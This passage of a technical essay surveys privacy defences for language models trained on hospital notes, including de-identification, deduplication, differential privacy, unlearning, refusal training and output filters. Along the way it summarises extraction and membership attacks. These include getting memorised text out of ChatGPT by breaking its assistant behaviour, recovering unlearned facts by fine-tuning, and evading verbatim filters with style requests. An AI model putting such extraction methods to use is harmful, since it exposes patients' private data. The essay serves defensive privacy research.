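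These results are weaker evidence against the Safe Harbor list than they first appear. Safe Harbor does not require hospitals to hide a patient's sex, the year of a visit or the type of insurance, so predicting these does not show that the list fails. Borough and month are the clearest examples of hidden facts that the models partly recovered.

The list also largely works as intended. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code are together unique for over half of US residents, but that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code are unique for about 0.04%. HHS acknowledges that some risk remains, and that a doctor's account of a patient's life may allow identification. But it does not treat a hospital's awareness of re-identification studies as actual knowledge that a recipient would use such methods, because Safe Harbor is meant to be simple to apply. According to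 *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018), a standard set by law also reduces a hospital's legal risk.

Safe Harbor is a reasonable minimum for sharing notes with researchers who have agreed not to identify anyone. It is less suited to a model on a public website, whose users have made no such promise. Expert Determination fits better there because the expert has to consider who will receive the data and what else they could know.

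### Removing repeated text

Deduplication removes repeated passages from training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured the effect of repetition in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the web text used to train GPT-style models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then generated text from the models and counted how often each sequence appeared in the output.

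A sequence that occurred 10 times in the training data appeared in the model's output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If a model reproduced text in proportion to its frequency, the ratio would be 10. The rate instead grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies, so doubling the copies would multiply the output by about eight. Doubling the number of passes through the data tripled the rate at nearly every level of repetition.

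The researchers then compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on a large web collection called C4 and the other on a copy of C4 with exact repeats of 50 tokens or more removed. Each model generated a million samples.

| | Original C4 | Deduplicated C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Different 400-character training passages produced | 1,427,212 | 68,090 |
| AUC for spotting them, compared with a smaller model | 0.88 | 0.87 |
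| AUC for spotting them, compared with zlib | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| AUC for spotting them, compared with lower-case text | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Deduplication cut the number of leaked passages by a factor of about 20. But an attacker who used a smaller model for comparison could recognise the remaining ones almost as well as before. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that removing repeats does not harm a model's perplexity and sometimes improves it.

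Deduplication does not protect a secret that occurs only once. Al Sahili and colleagues' fine-tuned models reproduced at least a third of the phone numbers that each appeared in only one planted email.

### Why hospital notes resist deduplication

Doctors copy text from one note to the next with small changes, so a patient's file contains many nearly identical passages. Suppose each of Ellen Marsh's 14 notes contains a 60-token paragraph about her hepatitis C, and her doctor updates a test result in the middle each time. No two copies share more than about 30 tokens in a row, so a program that looks for exact repeats of 50 tokens removes none of them. The model trains on nearly the same paragraph 14 times in every pass through the data.

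Kandpal and colleagues tested only exact copies and called near-duplicates an open problem. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, a later paper by Shilov and colleagues that Ronaghi and colleagues cite, found that models piece together memorised text from similar passages. A near-copy contributed up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and near-copies were common in real training data even after standard deduplication. At that rate, the 14 versions of Ellen Marsh's paragraph could contribute as much to memorisation as 11 exact copies.

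A hospital could search for similar passages instead of identical ones and keep only the latest version, but the changes between visits are often what a medical model needs to learn, such as a test result that rises over six months. Searching for identical passages mostly removes standard wording, such as lists of normal findings, which reveals the least about patients. The most damaging repetition may be too short for either method to catch. If a patient has 14 notes and each gives the date of birth followed by "HIV positive", the training data repeats that link 14 times, in only a few tokens each time, and the hospital can remove the link only by removing the date.

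### The European test for anonymous models

HIPAA's de-identification standard applies to the data. European regulators also ask whether the trained model itself is anonymous, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, does not cover anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed the question of model anonymity in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

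The board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and told regulators to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and insignificantly likely that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They should look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data and trained the model, and how well the model withstood attacks such as membership inference and extraction.

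De-identification and deduplication therefore count in a developer's favour, but they are not sufficient. The family-practice model would almost certainly fail, since an appointment reminder was enough to extract diagnoses. The BERT models trained on hospital notes are harder to judge, because attackers could not reliably link names to diagnoses but membership tests worked well.

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data remain personal for an organisation that can reverse the pseudonyms, but may not be personal for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR. Under this approach, a hospital that keeps the key to its pseudonyms and a company that receives only the scrubbed notes could have different obligations for the same text.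 The ruling did not concern language models, and a company that publishes a model would still have to consider what the people who download it might know.

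## Limiting what training retains and removing it afterwards

De-identification misses some identifiers, and deduplication does not protect a secret that occurs only once, so the model will probably still be trained on some private text. A developer can change the training procedure so that the model retains less of this text, or try to suppress what it has retained after training.

### Regularisation

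Regularisation is the usual remedy for overfitting, and Carlini and colleagues tested whether it also prevents memorisation. They applied three forms of it to their small LSTM.

Weight decay penalises large parameters during training. The LSTM did not overfit the full five megabytes of news, so the team trained it on 5% of the text to make it overfit. Weight decay reduced the overfitting but had no effect on the canary's exposure. Dropout switches off a random share of the model's units at each training step. The team trained ten models at each of several rates, from 0% to 90%, and found no statistically significant reduction in memorisation. Rates above 30% made the model less accurate.

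Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Limiting each parameter to 256 values shrank the model from 2.4 megabytes to 0.6, about a third of the size of the compressed training text. The loss rose only from 1.18 to 1.19, and the canary still ranked first and could be extracted. The shrunken model still had 4.8 million bits, far more than the roughly 30 needed to store a nine-digit number.

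The team also tried to find secrets automatically by training two models on separate parts of the data and removing any sentence to which one model assigned a much lower probability than the other did. This method missed some secrets, and it cannot detect a secret that occurs in both parts.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

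Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The factor e^ε limits how much more likely any result can become because a record was in the data, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The parameter δ is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that an HIV clinic trained its model on Ellen Marsh's record. If ε is 1.1, then e^ε is about 3, and (ignoring δ) no test of the model could justify raising that estimate above about 3%. If ε is 6, e^ε is about 400 and the limit rises to about 80%. Real attacks usually achieve far less than these limits allow, but a developer who relies on that is relying on experiments rather than on the differential privacy guarantee.

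### How DP-SGD works

Developers normally train models by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For each batch of records, they compute the gradient, which indicates how to adjust each parameter to lower the loss, and update the parameters accordingly. DP-SGD modifies this procedure to limit each record's influence.

1. Choose a batch of records at random.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record.
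3. Clip the gradients, by shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to each entry of the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size B and adjust the parameters.
6. After the last step, calculate the total ε from the noise multiplier, the batch size and the number of steps.

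If gᵢ is the gradient of record i, the adjustment in step 5 is

g̃ = (1/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise ]

Suppose a model has two parameters, the limit C is 1, and a batch contains three notes. Two ordinary notes have gradients of (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0). Ellen Marsh's note is unusual, so its gradient is larger, (6, 8), with length 10. Clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), and the three gradients then add up to (0.3, 1.2). With a noise multiplier of 1, the program might add noise of (0.7, −0.5), giving (1.0, 0.7). Removing her note would change the sum by a length of 1, about as much as the noise does, so nobody could reliably tell from the result whether her note was there.

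The noise also hides what the model should learn, unless the batch is large. If the gradients from 3,000 notes move a parameter in the same direction, their clipped sum can reach 3,000, while the noise stays at about 1. DP-SGD therefore works best with very large batches, and it preserves patterns that many records share.

### Canary tests

Carlini and colleagues trained their LSTM with DP-SGD at several values of ε, with one canary in the data. The maximum exact exposure was about 30.

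| ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| 200,000,000 | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

The search algorithm extracted the canary only from the unprotected model. Numbers absent from the training data can reach an exposure of 3 by chance, so the differences among the protected models mean little.

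Surprisingly, clipping and a little noise removed most of the canary's influence even with ε at a billion, which is too large to give a meaningful formal guarantee. The protected models were also less accurate, and learning less might have made them memorise less, but this can't be the whole explanation. An unprotected model trained with plain SGD had a higher loss than any model in the table, at 1.86, but its exposure was still 9.5.

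Accuracy fell steadily as the privacy guarantee tightened. The loss was 8% higher than the unprotected model's at an ε of one billion and 44% higher at an ε of 0.65. The team's implementation was also 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary training.

In *PrivLM-Bench* (2023), fully fine-tuned versions of the larger T5 models also exposed almost every canary, and differential privacy reduced this noticeably. *Just Fine-tune Twice* (2022) tests a variant that protects only the parts of the text that a detector marks as secret. It kept exposure about as low as DP-SGD did, with much better accuracy. But each canary occurred only once, and such canaries had an exposure below 3 even in the unprotected model, so the test could hardly have shown a failure.

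### A medical BERT with differential privacy

In *Learning and Evaluating a Differentially Private Pre-trained Language Model*, Hoory, Feder and colleagues (2021) trained BERT first on Wikipedia and books without differential privacy, then on MIMIC-III hospital notes using DP-SGD, with a total ε of 1.1.

Hoory and colleagues also had to protect BERT's vocabulary. Developers often build a new list of tokens from words common in their own data, and a rare surname on that list would reveal that it occurs in the notes. Hoory and colleagues counted how many 256-word passages contained each word, added noise with a standard deviation of 200 to each count, and dropped any word whose noisy count was below 982.5. A surname found in one passage would stay on the list only if the noise raised its count by nearly 1,000, which is very unlikely. This left 20,855 tokens instead of 29,157 and used 0.517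 of the total ε.

DP-SGD needed batches of about 128,000 examples, but the hardware could process only 8,192 at a time, so the researchers accumulated gradients over many rounds before each model update. To test for memorisation, they planted sequences of random tokens in the training data and asked the model to predict the middle token. BERT memorised the sequences when trained normally but not when trained with DP-SGD. The DP-SGD model was only slightly worse at finding medical terms in clinical notes.

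Hoory and colleagues define privacy for a single training example of 256 words. They calculate ε using 83 million examples, but the notes contain only 712 million words. That would be fewer than nine words per example, unless many examples repeat the same text. BERT's usual training procedure repeats text, hiding different words each time. If the team followed it, the privacy guarantee is weaker for a passage than for a single example.

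### The cost for a small clinical model

Large datasets make it easier to hide each record. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) worked with 44,778 MIMIC-III discharge summaries and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes. They compared three ways of using the same ε. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model.

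| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on the model itself | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| Artificial notes from a protected model | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |
| Distillation from two protected models | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |

Without differential privacy, the F1 score was 0.521. Distillation trains a small model using two larger ones, each trained on the real notes with half of the privacy budget ε. One larger model writes artificial notes, the other scores them for each code, and the small model learns to match those scores. Training the small model uses no further ε because it never trains on a real note.

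The best protected model had only 63% of the unprotected model's score. Scores tended to fall most for rarer codes. The F1 score for hypertension, the most common code, fell from 0.73 to 0.61, while the score for acid reflux, the tenth most common, fell from 0.53 to 0.25.

The membership test had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.51 on the protected models, no better than guessing. Dufour and Duncan conclude that adding some noise matters more than the exact ε. Their evidence is weak, because the test used no reference models and had an AUC of only 0.565 even on the unprotected model. A stronger attack might show a difference in leakage between an ε of 2 and an ε of 6.

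### VaultGemma

Google released *VaultGemma* in September 2025 as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2, with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The team chose a much smaller model and much larger batches than it would have used without differential privacy.

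| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, no protection | GPT-2 XL (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google estimates the gap at about five years of progress. Part of it may come from VaultGemma's training recipe, which is older than Gemma 3's. But differential privacy would be expected to cause the large drop on factual questions, because it limits how much a model learns about facts found in very few sequences.

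Developers can largely avoid these drawbacks by pre-training without protection and applying DP-SGD only to fine-tuning. According to Google's report, calling such a model private creates a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details in pre-training. The approach still protects patients whose notes a hospital uses to fine-tune a public model.

### What counts as one record

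A differential privacy guarantee applies to one unit of data, which the developer chooses. For VaultGemma, the unit is a sequence, and Google says the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

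Suppose a clinic trains a model on Ellen Marsh's 14 notes with an ε of 2 per note. In the worst case, the ε for a group of records is the ε for one record multiplied by the number of records, so the ε for her whole file is 28. Since e²⁸ is about 1.4 trillion, the guarantee gives her file practically no protection. Her notes repeat the same paragraph about hepatitis C, so the model can learn it as it would any common phrase.

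A hospital would do better to treat a patient's whole file as one record. *Controllable Synthetic Clinical Note Generation with Privacy Guarantees* (2024) defines its guarantee this way, by comparing datasets that differ in all the data about one person. Protecting whole files reduces the model's usefulness more than protecting single notes, because there are fewer records to hide among. The family-practice collection that Ronaghi and colleagues used, for example, has about 14 times as many notes as patients. The guarantee still does not cover information about a patient in other people's files, such as the family history in her sister's.

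Tests have shown the effect of repetition. Lukas and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned with differential privacy for each sentence still leaked about 3% of personal details. Google prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training texts and found no memorisation, exact or approximate. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue that such a sample consists mostly of text that occurs once, which models seldom memorise anyway. They instead used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile.

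VaultGemma completed 7.6% of these passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for the unprotected Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. Given five attempts, VaultGemma completed 9.8% and Gemma 2 completed 13.6%. Google has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot confirm that the passages were in it, and Diwan and colleagues did not test unseen passages for comparison. Some completions may be predictable text, but in one case VaultGemma completed the second half of a cryptographic hash, a random-looking string that no model could guess. Google's guarantee never covered repeated text, so these results do not contradict it.

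VaultGemma produced details of two real people when given 200 prompts such as "You can call Mark at". These could be chance matches, because the first names were common and there was no control group.

Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) report in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* that an attacker who can tamper with training data can weaken the protection differential privacy gives in practice.

### Indistinguishability and extraction

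Differential privacy makes it hard to tell whether a record was in the training data. Liu and colleagues proved in 2026 that this neither implies nor follows from resistance to extraction. Their argument uses a known limit on how far differential privacy lets an attacker improve on a guess. If the attacker's chance of producing a text without the model is p₀, then with the model it is at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

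With an ε of 2, the probability of a random nine-digit number can rise from one in a billion to about seven in a billion. A rare diagnosis with a p₀ of 1% can rise to about 7%. A common one with a p₀ of 40% can rise to 83%, so the model may readily output the common diagnosis without breaching the guarantee.

In experiments that fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails, DP-SGD reduced the share of text that an attacker could extract. Lowering ε further did not cut that share by orders of magnitude, and the gains were smallest for sequences of only ten tokens, about the length of a phone number in context.

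A common diagnosis that anyone could guess is hardly a disclosure for a patient. Repeated text is a harder case, because differential privacy compares the model with one trained on all the other records. If 13 other notes contain the same sentence about hepatitis C, both models may reproduce it, and the guarantee still holds.

### Unlearning and model editing

A developer who discovers private text in a finished model could retrain the model without it, but this is expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the parameters so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on the text. Model editing makes a small change to the parameters that seem to store one fact.

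Tests suggest that model editing and unlearning often hide facts without removing them. Patil, Hase and Bansal, in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), edited GPT-J to delete individual facts, then recovered them up to 38% of the time by looking for traces in the model's inner layers and asking rephrased questions. Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the deleted facts. On other deleted facts, which could not be inferred from the first set, the models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. An attacker who can download a model's weights can do the same. Both studies tested general knowledge, so the figures may differ for patient records.

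In January 2026, Szep and colleagues compared four defences on models fine-tuned on German medical text. The first was DP-SGD. The second, an unlearning method called UnDial, trains a model to match its own earlier predictions, but with lower probabilities for the private tokens. The third applied the same idea as a penalty during fine-tuning. The fourth was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other, in this case the one with personal details masked.

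The table shows how many names two Llama models produced from the discharge summaries. The attacker had the text before each name and, for the "right name" columns, also the name's first letter.

| Defence | Right name, 1B | Any name in the data, 1B | Right name, 8B | Any name in the data, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 1,604 | 48 | 5,469 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6 | 30 | 161 | 50 | 1,177 |
| UnDial | 31 | 1,587 | 51 | 1,195 |
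| DPO | 31 | 1,163 | 3 | 18 |

DPO worked best on the larger model and differential privacy on the smaller one, but these are single training runs, and results vary a lot between runs. The average number of correct names over repeated runs of the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 45.6 to 27.3 with DP-SGD, 29.0 with UnDial and 31.0 with DPO. Szep and colleagues describe the best result as a cut of about 40%. The number of different names fell only from 14.0 to between 13.0 and 13.8, so almost as many people were exposed as before.

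The penalty during fine-tuning backfired. Without the first-letter hint, the 1-billion-parameter model produced the right name 2,006 times with the penalty and once without it, although those 2,006 correct answers included only 17 different names.

The researchers used UnDial to unlearn about 20% of the names and tested the model on others, so they measured whether suppressing some names makes a model less likely to reveal the rest. This is relevant to a hospital that cannot list every name in its data. The study does not show whether UnDial deletes the names it targets, which is what a patient who asks the hospital to remove her name would need to know.

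The loss in performance depended on the task. On the discharge summaries, the 8-billion-parameter model's score for writing follow-up plans fell from 0.739 to 0.715 with DP-SGD, 0.701 with DPO and 0.635 with UnDial. On a set of only 2,553 pathology reports, DP-SGD cut the smaller model's score from 0.862 to 0.551. When the attacker took only the most likely continuation, they recovered no names even from the unprotected model. With 32 random continuations for each name, the attack produced the right name 63 times without protection and 60 times with DP-SGD, so the hospital would have given up a lot of performance for little measurable benefit.

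### Refusal training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can train a model to withhold private text. Developers also train commercial chat models to decline requests for personal details. Such training changes a model's outputs more reliably than what it has memorised. For example, Nasr and colleagues extracted thousands of memorised passages from ChatGPT by making it stop behaving like a chat assistant.

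The results for verbatim text are better. Liu and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B on passages from books. They estimated that, with about four billion queries, an attacker could extract 20% of the passages from the original model and 0.4% from one that had received both instruction training and ParaPO, a form of preference training against reciting. Limiting the token probabilities that the service returns reduced that to 0.03%. But they measured extraction of the exact words, so the model might still reveal the content in other words. Anyone who has the weights could also try to undo the training by fine-tuning the model.

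### Output filters

An output filter checks generated text against an index of the training data and blocks any match, without retraining or otherwise changing the model. If it blocks every run of ten matching tokens, the model can never output a longer passage verbatim.

However, a filter that blocks only exact copies misses reworded ones. Suppose a note reads "Ellen Marsh, 52, has chronic hepatitis C and is awaiting treatment". The filter blocks that sentence but allows "Ms Marsh, aged 52, is waiting to start treatment for hepatitis C", which discloses the same facts. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked all exact copies, and still got memorised text out by asking for it in a slightly different style. Near-copies are common even without such requests, as Google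 found with Gemma 3.

Short secrets are also hard to filter. A phone number may be only a few tokens long, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block many ordinary phrases. A developer can add a separate detector for phone numbers and similar formats, but diagnoses have no fixed format to detect. The filter can also reveal what is in the index, since an attacker who sees it cut off a passage learns that the passage is there. It offers no protection if someone can run the model without it.

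### Comparing the measures

Combining defences can protect less than using either one alone. Szep and colleagues applied DPO to a model they had already fine-tuned with DP-SGD. When they drew 32 random continuations for each name, the model produced the right name 107 times, compared with 42 for DPO alone and 91 for DP-SGD alone. In the books experiment, however, combining training with limits on access gave the best result.

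| Measure | What it stops | Cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, dropout, quantisation | Overfitting, but not memorisation of canaries | Small, except at high dropout rates | Direct tests, but on one small LSTM |
| DP-SGD | Memorisation of text confined to one protected unit | Lower accuracy, especially with little data; slow training and large batches | Strong: a mathematical proof and consistent canary tests, though neither covers repeated text |
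| Unlearning and editing | Some direct recall of chosen text | Some accuracy; the developer must know what to delete | Weak: attackers recovered many deleted facts |
| Refusal and preference training | Most ordinary attempts to elicit private or verbatim text | Usually a small loss of accuracy | Mixed: large reductions in some tests, but a successful attack on ChatGPT |
| Output filters | Exact copies of indexed text | An index of the training data; no use once the weights are public | Strong for exact copies, poor for paraphrases |
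| Limits on returned probabilities | Attacks that rely on those probabilities | Less information for legitimate users | One study, on text from books |
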